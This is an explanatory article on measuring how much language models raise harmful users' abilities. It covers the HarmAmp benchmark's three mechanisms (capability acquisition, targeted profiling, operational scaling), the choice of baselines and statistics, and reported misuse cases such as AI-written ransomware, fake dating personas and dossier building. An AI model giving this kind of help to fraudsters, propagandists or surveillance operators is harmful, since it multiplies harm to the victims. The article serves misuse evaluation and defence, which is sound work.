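# How a language model adds to a harmful user's abilities: capability acquisition, targeted profiling and operational scaling

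## What uplift is, and the three ways an assistant gives it

In research on the misuse of artificial intelligence, uplift is how much more a person can achieve with a model than without it. The model is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to write text and computer code on request, and that most people use as a chat assistant. Developers, governments and outside researchers use the concept to judge how much an assistant would help someone who wants to defraud, hack or injure others. Every such judgement needs a baseline, which is the tools and help the assessor assumes the person would have without the model, such as a web search.

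Uplift is what an assistant adds to what a user could already do, so a harmful answer doesn't always provide it. Suppose a user asks how a common investment scam works, and the assistant explains it. The answer may break the developer's rules, and a safety test that counts refusals would record a failure. But banks and consumer agencies describe the same scams in public warnings, and if the user could have learned as much from half an hour with a search engine, the assistant only saved him half an hour. An answer that looks innocent can also provide a lot of uplift. For example, a polite, correctly spelled translation of a letter can greatly help a swindler who doesn't speak the language of the people he writes to.

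Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, build a research programme on this gap. They define harmful capability uplift as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. They argue that most safety testing instead checks whether the model ever produces dangerous content. Red-teaming, where testers deliberately try to draw harmful output from a model, ends once that output appears. It doesn't test whether a user could act on the output, and the published reports rarely compare the results with what a motivated person could manage using ordinary tools. Expert grading has a similar limit. Vaccaro and colleagues cite Google's practice of asking specialists whether its Gemini models could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A high score would show that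 the answers were accurate, but not what a less expert reader could do with them or whether they were available elsewhere.

In AI policy, the same comparison is called marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) asked what additional risk society faces from models that anyone can download and run, compared with older technologies, closed models or some other reference point. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended that policymakers centre their reasoning on that question, and gave search engines as an example of an older technology. Uplift is narrower because it covers only what a user gains when attempting a task, while marginal risk covers the effect on society and so also depends on existing defences. A swindler may gain a lot from an assistant and still fail because the victims' banks stop the transfers.

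Uplift depends on more than the model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes a user's assisted capability as a function of three quantities: what the user can do unaided, what the AI system can do, and the external access available to the two together. The function is schematic and has no fitted values, but it implies that the same model gives different uplift to different people, so a figure for "the uplift of model X" means little without a specified user and task. The function also doesn't guarantee a gain, since an assistant that confidently supplies a wrong step can leave a beginner worse off than a textbook would.

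The word itself rather hides that possibility. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that "uplift" implies an improvement, while "treatment effect", the usual term in trials for the difference an intervention makes, can be positive, null or negative. The guidelines also list conflicting uses among the organisations that matter most in this field:

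- RAND, a research institute, counts any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI.
- The UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) ties the term to bad actors and real-world harmful tasks.
- Anthropic has a similar focus but gives no methodological definition.
- OpenAI seldom uses the word, and in the 2024 document that the guidelines cite it means the change in performance from one model version to the next, which is not a fact about any human user.

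Readers who see "uplift" in a company's safety report should therefore check which sense applies. The experimental study *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) takes a compatible view, that uplift is not well defined and that its meaning should follow from an explicit risk model, which states who attempts what and how harm would result.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines an uplift study as one that evaluates human performance on a task with and without AI assistance. Once the user, task and baseline are fixed, uplift can be calculated as a ratio. Vaccaro and colleagues divide assisted performance by unassisted performance. A ratio of 1 means no uplift, and a ratio of 5 means that people do five times as well with the model. If the user could not do the task at all without the model, the denominator is zero and the ratio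 is infinite, which they treat as a sign of a novel capability that deserves the closest scrutiny.

A ratio measures the size of the gain but not its source. A swindler who used to write 20 messages a day and now sends 200 with an assistant has a ratio of 10. A beginner who could not run a scam last month but can run one today with an assistant has an infinite ratio, even if he has only one victim. The two ratios are hard to compare because the assistant increased the swindler's output but gave the beginner a new ability.

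### Three things a user can lack

*Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, published in June 2026 by Guo, Xu and Ritter of the Georgia Institute of Technology, introduces a benchmark called HarmAmp. It contains 432 malicious and 446 benign scenarios across twelve categories of risk, and in each one a simulated user talks with an assistant over several turns. A malicious scenario was included only if a language model judged that the harm required meaningful help beyond what a web search or a standard reference provides, and the researchers then checked those judgements. They did not measure uplift in people, so HarmAmp assumes that its malicious scenarios involve uplift and tests whether an assistant will go along with them.

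Each scenario also has a label for the main way the assistant makes the user more dangerous. Guo and colleagues define the labels by the user's primary deficit, which is what the user lacks and the model supplies.

In capability acquisition, the user lacks the technical knowledge to produce the harmful result alone, and the assistant fills one gap after another in his understanding or execution, like an expert on call. For example, a beginner at fraud has heard that people make money by deceiving strangers online, but he does not know how such a scheme works, why anyone believes it, or at what point most attempts fail. He asks, gets an explanation, misunderstands part of it and asks again. A public warning about scams would have given him the outline but not answered his follow-up questions, so any uplift probably comes from those answers.

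A second swindler needs no such lesson, because she has worked this way for years. She has everything that one retired man has posted in public since 2023, but she hasn't worked out from it what he worries about, whom he trusts, or when he is alone. Guo and colleagues call this kind of help targeted profiling. The user supplies data about a particular target, usually bit by bit, and the model combines it into intelligence that the user can act on and could not have derived alone. The user lacks the ability to analyze and combine the data. The assistant's answer may contain no information about fraud and no individual fact that was not already in the posts. The requirement that the user could not have derived the intelligence alone is hard to meet when there are only a few dozen posts, which a patient person can read in an evening, but it becomes easier to meet as the amount of material grows.

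Guo and colleagues reserve the term "operational scaling" for a user who already has an approach that works for a single instance and uses the model to adapt and multiply it across targets, channels or formats. Suppose a third swindler has one message that works. He wants it in four more languages, in versions for text message and telephone, and in variants for several hundred recipients. He learns nothing from the assistant about fraud or his victims, and the variants may well be worse than the original, but the assistant gives him the production capacity he lacks.

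One person could go through all three situations in a month. HarmAmp gives each scenario a single label, for its dominant mechanism, and treats the labels as mutually exclusive. This is a convention for sorting test cases. An actual fraud can involve more than one kind of help, and what the user lacks can change as they learn.

### Earlier forms of the idea

These mechanisms were described before they had their current names. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a forecast that grew out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017, predicted that AI would expand existing threats in three ways: more actors would be able to carry out an attack, attacks would become more frequent, and more targets would be worth attacking. It based this on three properties of AI systems: efficiency, scalability and ease of diffusion. It calls a system efficient if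 it completes a task more quickly or cheaply than a human could, and scalable if more computing power or more copies let it complete many more instances of the task. Diffusion is easy because attackers can generally get software and scientific findings with much less trouble than hardware. As efficient systems spread, more people become able to carry out an attack. Scalability lets those who were already able to do so attack far more often. Both changes make it worthwhile to attack targets that were not worth the effort before.

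Brundage and colleagues' leading example was spear phishing, in which the attacker writes to a chosen person under a false identity and uses facts about that person to seem credible. The most advanced attacks took skilled labour, because somebody had to pick the target, research the target's contacts and write a plausible message. Attackers therefore faced a trade-off between scale and effectiveness, and crude mass phishing was profitable only because of its volume. The researchers predicted that automation would weaken this trade-off and make finely targeted attacks more common. They noted that an attacker might no longer even need to speak the victim's language.

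All three of HarmAmp's mechanisms are recognisable in the 2018 account, but the emphasis differs. In the 2018 account, new actors become able to attack largely because automated labour is cheap and easy to obtain, whereas HarmAmp's novice becomes able to because the assistant teaches him. Brundage and colleagues did foresee that low-skill individuals might gain high-skill means of attack, but their example was automation in physical weapons, which spares the user from learning the skill. They were also forecasting the effects of AI in general, on the assumption that adequate defences would not be developed, and they did not measure what anyone gained.

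Two years later, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the language model GPT-3, applied similar reasoning to text. It observed that spam, phishing, fraudulent essays and con artists' pretexts all depend on people who can write well enough, and that a model that writes well could make these activities easier to carry out and more effective. The researchers also monitored forums where people of low and middling skill discussed disinformation, malware and computer fraud. They found considerable discussion of misuse after the previous model, GPT-2, was released in 2019, but fewer experiments and no successful deployments afterwards. Professional threat analysts they consulted saw no discernible change in the operations of well-resourced groups.

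Their reasons bear on each kind of help. Nobody had convincingly shown that language models beat existing ways of producing text, and methods for targeting or controlling the content were at a very early stage. Unreliability limited scale, because a disinformation bot that wrote coherently 99 per cent of the time would still need a human to catch the remaining 1 per cent. This finding was about the models of 2020, and the researchers expected later ones to attract more interest from malicious actors. In 2026 Guo and colleagues cited a threat-intelligence report from August 2025 about a novice who developed ransomware with a model guiding the debugging.

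Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, came closest to the vocabulary used here. Their catalogue of 21 risks included a section on malicious uses, which began by suggesting that language models could increase a person's capacity to cause harm intentionally by automating the production of targeted text or code. They argued that a model would save scammers little on sending mass email, which already cost almost nothing, but could make messages more personal and persuasive. It could also continue the conversation after the automated opening, when a human scammer usually had to take over. They classed this risk as "anticipated", meaning that further work was needed to establish how likely and how serious it was.

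Their scheme split profiling between two categories. Simulating a person to predict a victim's reactions came under fraud, in the chapter on malicious uses. Inferring private traits came under information hazards, the harms that true information can do. That category also included the case of a model that could infer from voting records and other material which members of parliament would take a bribe. This case fits HarmAmp's definition of targeted profiling almost exactly.

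HarmAmp has a similar difficulty. Guo and colleagues use the three labels when describing how they built the scenarios, but their abstract names only two axes along which models amplify harm: wider access to domain expertise, which lets novices produce specialised harmful content, and scale beyond what manual effort can match. Capability acquisition lies on the first axis and operational scaling on the second. The swindler with the retired man's posts fits neither cleanly, because she is not a novice and has only one victim. One could say that the assistant gives her an analyst's expertise, or that it saves her hours of reading and so belongs with scale. Both descriptions are partly right, but they leave out that data limits this kind of help, since without the posts the assistant has nothing to analyse, however much it could explain about fraud and however many messages it could write.

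An assessor who merges the three kinds of help will compare the wrong things, because each needs its own comparison, measurement and place in a risk estimate. The relevant measures are whether the beginner can now succeed at all, how much better the woman with the posts understands the victim, and how many more usable attempts the man with the working message can make.

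## Choosing what to compare the assistant against

An assessor has to choose the comparison before measuring anything, because the same performance can look alarming against one baseline and trivial against another. A beginner who writes a convincing scam email with an assistant does much better than someone starting from a blank page, but only a little better than someone who copies the example on a bank's warning page. The assessor first names the actor and lists what the actor already has, then picks the comparison and decides which outcome to measure.

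*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025), a set of voluntary guidelines from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, is a useful guide to naming the actor. It is a second draft, and NIST, the US standards agency that houses the institute, invited comments on it until 15 March 2025 in *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The draft asks developers to write "threat profiles" before they train a model. A threat profile describes who might misuse the model, what chain of tasks leads to the harm, which of those tasks the model could help with, and what harm would follow. One capability may need several profiles. In the draft's example, a criminal organisation and a state would use automated search for software vulnerabilities differently.

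The list of resources should cover the particular actor's skill, time, money and helpers as well as software. Two cases in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* show why. Attackers who look for software vulnerabilities already had free tools that automate much of the search, and the paper judged in early 2024 that openly downloadable models added little to the risk. People who make fake sexual images of others without consent had Photoshop for years, but many likely users couldn't work it well. The paper found a considerable added risk in this case because a model adapted to the purpose is much easier for non-experts to use. The judgement about vulnerabilities also rested on a stated assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders, so it needs checking again with each generation of models.

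The right comparison depends on the decision it will inform. A government studying how language models have changed fraud should compare them with the tools fraudsters had before. A developer deciding whether to let people download a model should compare that with offering the same model only through its own service. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* allows both comparisons, as well as hypothetical baselines, but it warns against assuming that the restricted service is safe, since users can get around its safeguards. Its procedure has six steps: identifying the threat, describing the existing risk, describing the existing defences, looking for evidence of added risk, asking how easily defenders could respond, and stating the uncertainties and assumptions. The researchers checked seven published misuse analyses against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six may still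 be correct, but none could show on its own that open models had increased the risk to society.

The assessor should choose the outcome in advance, and it has to be something that people can attempt both with and without the model. The choice of outcome can change the result. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They registered completion of a three-task sequence as the main outcome but also recorded partial progress, and only the partial measures showed a possible benefit from LLM assistance.

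Researchers can't ask volunteers to commit the crime, so they usually measure a harmless proxy for it. Vaccaro and colleagues propose testing proxies before trusting them, by scoring tasks on 18 features, such as complexity and the expertise required, and checking whether results on one task predict results on similar ones. The idea is sound, but the details are not yet worked out. In the main text, they require a proxy to explain more than a quarter of the variation in performance on related tasks. In the appendix, they require only a correlation of 0.25 between uplift on the proxy and uplift on the target, which corresponds to about 6 per cent of the variation. In an appendix example with assumed values, a biology proxy gets an 88 per cent chance of being valid, but two tasks with nothing in common would get 68 per cent with the same values.

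### Three conditions and two ratios

Once these choices are made, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three experimental conditions:

- People work alone, with a web search, documentation and whatever else they would normally have. Taking these away would make the unassisted group look artificially weak.
- The AI system does the task alone.
- People work with the AI system, through the same interface that they would meet in real use.

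In symbols, the uplift ratio is:

U = HAI / H

Here HAI is the performance of people with the AI system and H is the performance of people alone. The synergy ratio compares the assisted people with whichever did better unaided, the people or the system:

S = HAI / max(H, AI)

A value of S above 1 means that users working with the model do better than either the users or the model alone. Suppose 10 per cent of beginners pass a test alone, the model alone passes 60 per cent of the time, and 40 per cent of beginners pass with the model. Then U is 4 and S is about 0.67. The assistant has helped the beginners a great deal, but they would have done better by handing in its answers unchanged. In such a case, U is likely to rise as users learn when to trust the model, even if the model stays the same. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found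 that models working alone often outscored the novices they assisted.

The AI-alone condition is most useful for tasks whose output is text or code. A chat assistant can't handle a pipette, so it scores zero alone on physical laboratory tasks, S equals U, and the condition adds no information. Hong and colleagues ran only two groups, one with language models and one without.

A study needs to specify the assisted condition, including any safeguards, as carefully as the unassisted one. Vaccaro and colleagues list the factors most likely to raise assisted performance: practice with the model, extra tools and workflows, more computing power per answer, specialised training of the model, and repeated use. Hong and colleagues switched off the models' safety classifiers, so participants in their trial may have been able to learn more from the models than an ordinary customer could.

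#### Why one number is not enough

Vaccaro and colleagues favour the ratio because it is easy to grasp and has no units, which lets assessors compare tasks that are scored differently. But a ratio can mislead on its own. Suppose an assistant raises beginners' success on a difficult fraud task from 2 to 8 per cent, a ratio of 4 and a difference of 6 percentage points. On an easier task, it raises success from 50 to 60 per cent, a ratio of only 1.2 but a difference of 10 points. If 1,000 people attempt each task, the assistant adds 60 successes on the difficult one and 100 on the easy one. The ratio shows how much the assistant lowers the barrier to a task, but an assessor needs the difference to estimate the number of additional victims. A report should give both, along with the two success rates.

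Success rates also limit how high the ratio can go. If half of the unassisted people succeed, U can't exceed 2 however good the assistant is, and a rule that flags ratios of 5 or more could never flag a task that more than a fifth of people manage alone. With subjective scores, the ratio depends on where the scale begins. A rise from 2 to 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 doubles the score, but on a scale from 0 to 4 the same rise is from 1 to 3, which triples it.

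Readers should also check which ratio a study reports. Zhang and colleagues describe assisted novices as 4.16 times more accurate, but the confidence interval they give is for an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure. Their adjusted accuracies were roughly 5 per cent without the models and just over 17 per cent with them, which is an uplift ratio of about 3.4 and a difference of about 12 percentage points.

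If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio of assisted to unaided success rates is infinite. That is a sensible warning when the task really is impossible without the model, but a small experiment can produce the same result by chance. If ten people try unaided and all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. If 76 people try and all fail, the upper limit falls to about 4 per cent. The ratio is also infinite whether 1 per cent or 90 per cent of the assisted people succeed, so researchers again need to report the difference between the two success rates alongside it.

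#### How many people a test needs

Most behavioural researchers try mainly to avoid claiming an effect that isn't there. For safety studies, Vaccaro and colleagues put more weight on not missing a real effect, because they consider missing a dangerous model worse than raising a false alarm. They recommend choosing the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, for example a U of 5, and recruiting enough people to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting it at the conventional 5 per cent significance level.

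The number of people a trial needs depends heavily on the baseline success rate. By the standard approximation for comparing two success rates, detecting a rise from 10 to 50 per cent requires about 28 people in each group. Detecting a rise from 2 to 10 per cent, which is also fivefold, requires about 220. Researchers often don't know the baseline beforehand. Hong and colleagues planned for 18.8 per cent of the group without language models to complete the main sequence, but only 6.6 per cent did. This left the trial with about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

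Earlier studies were mostly smaller. Vaccaro and colleagues tabulate nine public evaluations of models on harmful tasks, and four don't state how many people took part. Some of the others had only eight or ten people per condition. The ratios that could be calculated run from 0.94 to 2.5, and only one study released its data. A "not significant" result from a study this small is weak evidence of safety. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore ask for equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out an effect larger than a limit set in advance.

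They also want lenient corrections when a study tests many outcomes at once, since strict corrections can hide real risks. But leniency makes false positives more likely. With 20 independent outcomes, no real effect on any of them and no correction, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will look significant. Their compromise is to publish the results with and without correction.

### When a web search is the wrong comparison

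A web search is probably the most common baseline in discussions of misuse. It suits capability acquisition, because a beginner would otherwise look for the knowledge online, but it doesn't suit targeted profiling or operational scaling.

For the woman who has everything that one retired man has posted since 2023, the realistic alternative to the assistant is an investigator's time, either her own or that of someone she pays. The assessor should therefore ask how many hours a person would need to reach equally accurate conclusions. The answer also shows whether the assistant let her do something new or only do it sooner. A search engine would only return the posts she already has, so comparing the assistant against one would credit it with the entire analysis, including the part she could have done herself.

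When a harmful user already has one working message and wants many variants, the assistant should be compared with the other ways he could produce them, not with a search engine, because he already has the information he needs. He could fill names into a template, run the text through translation software, or hire people to write and translate. Each alternative sets a different standard. Templates are almost free but produce messages that look alike, while hired writers produce better ones but charge for them. A fair comparison counts only the messages he could send, so if an assistant produces 300 variants and half are useless, only 150 count.

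| Kind of help | What to compare the assistant with | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Capability acquisition | Web search, reference works and public tutorials | Share of people who complete the task |
| Targeted profiling | An investigator working on the same material | Hours or cost per profile of equal accuracy |
| Operational scaling | Templates, translation software and hired labour | Usable attempts per hour or per unit of money |

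HarmAmp applies the search baseline to capability acquisition, targeted profiling and operational scaling. Guo and colleagues call this screening criterion "substantive amplification". Two other criteria require a usable result, such as working code or a strategy for a specific target, and a task that divides naturally into at least three stages. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged each candidate and checked whether those that failed could be rewritten to meet all three criteria. The process discarded a quarter of the malicious candidates, and 242 of the 432 malicious scenarios in the benchmark are rewrites.

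Nobody attempted the tasks with a search engine. The screening model only estimated what a search would achieve, and a model that can already produce the answer may be unreliable at estimating how hard it would be for a beginner to look up. The criterion is also too easy to satisfy for the 36 per cent of scenarios that Guo and colleagues label as profiling or scaling, because a search engine does not analyse a person's posts or write 300 messages.

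Guo and colleagues tested whether the benchmark captures amplification by comparing how often assistants produced harmful completions when the simulated user made the whole request at once and when the user spread it over a conversation. The user has the assistant in both cases, so the difference shows how the form of the request affects compliance, but not how far the user would have got alone. A small human study could fill part of this gap. Volunteers could attempt harmless equivalents of a random sample of scenarios with ordinary tools, and the researchers could then check how often the screening model had been right.

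### Keeping AI out of the control arm

For capability acquisition, the obvious control group is people with internet access but no language model. This is harder to arrange than it used to be, because search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, so control participants may get help from a language model just by searching.

Hong and colleagues dealt with this by having participants work on computers and phones that the study provided. Firewalls on the devices and the network blocked the websites of language-model companies and the AI summaries in search engines, and software recorded which applications and pages participants used. In the exit survey, which relied on participants to admit breaking the rules, 4 of the 76 people in the control arm reported occasionally using AI tools for the study, in at most a quarter of sessions. Excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

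Zhang and colleagues relied more on instructions. They told control participants not to use language models and to search through Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI Overview. Their own platform logged every call to a model, but they could not rule out chatbot use elsewhere. They argue that participants had little reason to cheat, since most of those doing the written tasks were on-site staff whose hourly pay didn't depend on their scores. Ten participants also alternated between the two conditions from task to task. This controls for differences in ability, but someone who learns a method from a model in one task may still remember it in a later control task.

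Leaks of this kind normally make uplift look smaller than it is. Suppose 10 per cent of people succeed without a model and 30 per cent succeed with one, a true ratio of 3. If a tenth of the control arm secretly uses a model and benefits fully, its success rate rises to 12 per cent and the measured ratio falls to 2.5. The problem gets worse as models improve, because the people who secretly use them get more help. It could also affect the comparisons for profiling and scaling, since a hired investigator or translator may now use a language model unless the contract forbids it and somebody checks.

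A control group with no exposure to AI has a different drawback, because fewer and fewer people work in those conditions. Someone attempting a fraud today will see AI answers on an ordinary search page. A trial that removes those answers estimates what language models as a whole have added to the older internet, while one that keeps them estimates what a dedicated assistant adds to today's internet, which will usually be less. Both comparisons are legitimate, but readers can't tell which one was made if a report says only "compared with internet access".

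The control arm can also be too weak. Hong and colleagues let participants read discussion forums but not post in them, and blocked email and messaging, to simulate a novice without outside help. Their control arm would understate what an actor who has knowledgeable friends or can hire an expert could do without the model.

### A baseline that moves

The same problem arises when a new model is compared with earlier ones. In its draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute tells developers to account for the alternatives that malicious actors already have, "such as existing models or other digital tools", and to assess the added risk relative to that baseline. There is a good case for this, because if a scammer can already download an equally capable model, a company that withholds its own does little to protect the scammer's victims and denies everyone else the benefits.

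If every developer compares its model only with its rivals' models, nobody measures how much all the models together have added to users' abilities. Suppose ten models are released in turn, and each raises beginners' success rate on a task by 10 per cent over the model before it. Each has a ratio of 1.1 and looks harmless, but together they multiply the success rate by 1.1 to the tenth power, or about 2.6. If 10 per cent of beginners could do the task before the first model, 26 per cent can do it with the last. This calculation assumes the same task and the same sort of user at every step, and the success rate can't rise above 100 per cent.

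Small increases are also very hard to detect. A trial would need around 24,000 people in each group to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 11 per cent, but only about 140 to detect the full rise from 10 to 26 per cent. A developer who tests each model only against the previous one will therefore tend to find no significant difference each time, even when reporting the data honestly.

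Comparison with rivals also depends on what "available" means. A rival's model isn't a full substitute for the one under assessment if it costs more, refuses more requests or has a provider that closes the accounts of people who misuse it. When anyone can download a model, its developer can't take back the copies, so it remains part of what every later user already has, and every later developer can cite it in their own comparisons.

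Evaluators can instead keep one baseline fixed, such as a web search without AI answers, and measure each new model against it. Banks and police forces need this comparison because they built their defences for the attackers of an earlier period. But it gets harder to reproduce as the older internet disappears and volunteers who have never used a language model become rarer.

Human studies are also slow and can take months to plan, run and analyse. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest fitting a regression to earlier human studies, using it to predict the uplift of new models from their standard benchmark scores, and running new trials only as spot checks or when a forecast is worrying. The regression works only if the earlier studies measured uplift against the same baseline. The nine evaluations in their table differ in tasks, scoring and design, so there is little to fit it to at present.

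For now, an assessor can compare each model with both the fixed baseline and the best other tool the actor could get today, and report both results. For the last of the ten models, the results would be 2.6 against the baseline and 1.1 against the best other tool. The developer can use the 1.1 when deciding whether to release the model, and banks can use the 2.6 when estimating how much additional fraud to prepare for.

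## Working out which of the three is happening

The right comparison depends on the kind of help, so an assessor has to identify that first. The subject of the conversation is a poor guide. Two people can ask for the same fraudulent letter, one because he doesn't know what it should say and the other because she has written hundreds and wants to save time. The three kinds of help differ in what the user lacks, so an assessor can imagine that the user already had one of the missing things and ask whether the assistant would still have made much difference.

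### Three questions about the user

Would the help still matter if the user already had:

- an expert's knowledge of the method? If not, the help was capability acquisition.
- a finished, accurate report on the target? If not, it was targeted profiling.
- a large staff? If not, it was operational scaling.

Each imaginary gift has to be narrow, or the questions won't distinguish the three cases. The expert's knowledge covers the method but no facts about the target, and it gives the user no extra time. The report contains only what someone could work out from the material the user has. The staff have only the user's own skills, because experts on the staff would supply knowledge as well as labour, and almost every case would then look like scaling.

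Requests involving other languages can still be hard to classify. A swindler who wants his one working message in four more languages is usually scaling, even though a staff who speak only his own language couldn't translate it. Scaling requires a method that already works for a single target, and the assistant is helping him spread one he already has. Someone who has to hold a live conversation in a language he doesn't speak lacks a skill, because he can't get through even one conversation without help.

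Sometimes the help would still matter whichever single gift the user received. Suppose a beginner wants to defraud 300 people. If he had an expert's knowledge, he would still have to run 300 conversations alone, and if he had a staff of twenty instead, none of them would know how the fraud works. He would need both gifts to do without the assistant, so the assessor should record both capability acquisition and operational scaling. If the help hardly mattered to the user even without any gift, there is little uplift and the case needs no label.

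Real misuse usually runs over many exchanges, so the assessor should split it into steps and ask the questions at each one. A part of the work counts as a step if the user would have to do something else to replace it. The main mechanism is the one whose removal would most reduce what the user achieved, even if another fills more of the transcript. A user might ask for forty rewordings of a message and only once ask why victims stop replying, and that one answer could help the user more than all the rewordings. If removing a second mechanism would also noticeably change the result, the assessor should record it too. The assessor should also record what they know about the user's earlier abilities and how they know it, because every answer depends on that.

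### How HarmAmp assigns its labels

Guo and colleagues have an easier task because they invent their users, so they don't have to find out what each user lacked. Each malicious scenario in HarmAmp has a plan with an average of 4.2 steps. The plan describes the user's skill, motivation and knowledge gap, and specifies the harmful product that the conversation should end in and the scenario's single label.

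Each step has its own label, which is knowledge transfer, targeting, artifact production or scaling. Artifact production, where the model makes something such as a document or a program, is not one of the three labels for whole plans and can fall under any of them. When the model writes a program, for example, it supplies knowledge to a user who can't code but saves time for one who can. An assessor who uses the step labels should ask the three questions again wherever the model produces something. HarmAmp's plans also list the data the user brings to each step. This is worth copying because profiling requires material about a target that the user has provided or the model has collected.

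Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the plans and labels, and human annotators then verified them. This is a weaker check than having people label the plans independently, because a reviewer who sees "capability acquisition" beside a plausible plan has little reason to object, even if the plan also includes some profiling. Having two people label the same sample without seeing the model's labels would better show how often the categories are clear.

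#### What the shares mean

Of the benchmark's 432 malicious scenarios, 275 (63.7 per cent) are labelled capability acquisition, 100 (23.1 per cent) targeted profiling and 57 (13.2 per cent) operational scaling. These figures are not an estimate of how common each kind of help is in the world.

The scenarios began as single requests in HarmBench and Hex-Phi, two existing test sets that researchers built to see whether models refuse. The requests were chosen because a model ought to refuse them, not sampled from what criminals ask for. Many are probably requests for instructions, the obvious thing to include in such a test, and these tend to become capability acquisition scenarios.

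Claude then changed the mix by rewriting 56 per cent of the malicious scenarios to fit the screening criteria. Guo and colleagues suggested putting a one-step request inside a larger operation, asking for a finished product instead of general information, or adding constraints and a specific target to something that is easy to look up. In one of their examples, a request for an offensive reply to a tweet, which involved no profiling or scaling, becomes a harassment campaign that profiles the target from old posts and spreads material across several platforms. Other rewrites add technical difficulty, which favours capability acquisition, so it's hard to say how the shares changed overall.

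Requiring tasks to have at least three distinct stages probably underrepresents scaling in particular. Someone who wants volume may send the same simple request repeatedly, and the screening would either discard that request or make it more elaborate.

### Documented cases

Most public evidence about real misuse comes from AI companies' reports on accounts they have closed. These reports cover only accounts that a company detected and chose to write about. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, says that its cases are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. Anthropic also can't track propaganda once it leaves the chat, and it sees little of what the same people do with other companies' models or with models on their own computers. The cases are good evidence that a kind of help occurs, but they can't show how often.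 Anthropic doesn't use HarmAmp's labels, so the cases are sorted here by applying the three questions to its published summaries.

The ransomware seller in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) is a fairly clear case of capability acquisition. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. According to *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the report, the seller had only basic coding skills and the ransomware was AI-generated. An expert programmer could have written it without the model, but twenty more people with basic skills could not have, and a report on a particular victim would not have helped. The seller's customers could attack many victims, but that scale came from the seller's business rather than the model. An assessor should label the case by what the model did for the seller and count the customers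 later, when estimating the harm.

The same report describes North Korean operatives who fraudulently obtained remote jobs at technology companies to earn money for the regime. Sorted by subject, most of their use of Claude looked like ordinary work. Front-end development, the visible part of websites and apps, made up 61 per cent of it, and programming and scripting another 26 per cent. Anthropic found that the workers seemed unable to do basic technical tasks or communicate professionally without the model, so they lacked knowledge and skill. "Acquisition" is a slightly misleading word for this, because they apparently hadn't learned to do the work themselves and would lose the ability along with their accounts, whereas the ransomware seller still has his program after Anthropic bans him.

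A user can work on a dangerous subject without acquiring much new capability. Anthropic also reports on a researcher studying avian influenza who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. It judged that Claude gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and that the uplift was limited. Anthropic attributes this partly to its safety filters, which confined the work to its weaker models. The user was also a working scientist who already had much of the relevant knowledge. Anthropic doesn't claim that the researcher intended harm.

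#### Help with volume

A campaign in Kenya is an example of operational scaling almost by itself. One person asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 tweets that praised a government minister or attacked the opposition, and wanted them to read like ordinary people's spontaneous opinions. The operator had already chosen the political messages and used the same routine to advertise retail brands. Anthropic concluded that the model's main value to the operation was "volume and the appearance of authenticity". A large enough group of people with the operator's own skills could have written the tweets. Writing in many convincing voices may also take some talent that the operator lacked, but the summary contains too little evidence to record a second mechanism.

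The campaign also failed. Although the assistant had multiplied the operator's output, Anthropic found no sign that the posts had influenced anyone outside the network, so it put the campaign in the lowest of six categories for reach.

A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps that promised human matches but secretly used Claude to supply most of the conversation. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted over 4,700 AI personas, at least 25,000 people who talked to them, and roughly 2.36 million messages. The studio also hired about one person for every three personas to do things the model couldn't, such as live video calls. The staff question is unusually easy to answer here because the studio had a staff and used the model as a much larger one. The case also shows how much any count of mechanisms depends on the unit, since it has the same weight as a fraud with a single victim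 if we count operations, but at least 25,000 times the weight if we count people deceived.

A surveillance system in Mali fits less well. Anthropic describes a subscriber, probably an independent consultant, who used Claude to build a platform for the state intelligence service that covers about 25 million SIM cards and can produce a dossier on any phone number. Claude designed the software, but local models run the finished platform, so Claude did not do the profiling itself. If the consultant was a competent engineer, he lacked production capacity, because a team of similar engineers would have made Claude unnecessary. But HarmAmp defines operational scaling as multiplying something that already works, and he was building one large system. An assessor can at best record the missing capacity and note that usable attempts per hour would be a meaningless measure here.

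### Cases with two mechanisms

Profiling and scaling are often hard to separate, because enough investigators could usually do what the model did. Another China-based operation used Claude to compile dossiers on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures across Asia, including anything that could serve as leverage over them. One operator ran four lines of work at once. Anthropic says that the unit once had many teams of analysts and that a single office now produces thousands of investigations a month. The case fits both categories because the operation would not have needed Claude if it had already had the dossiers or still had its old staff.

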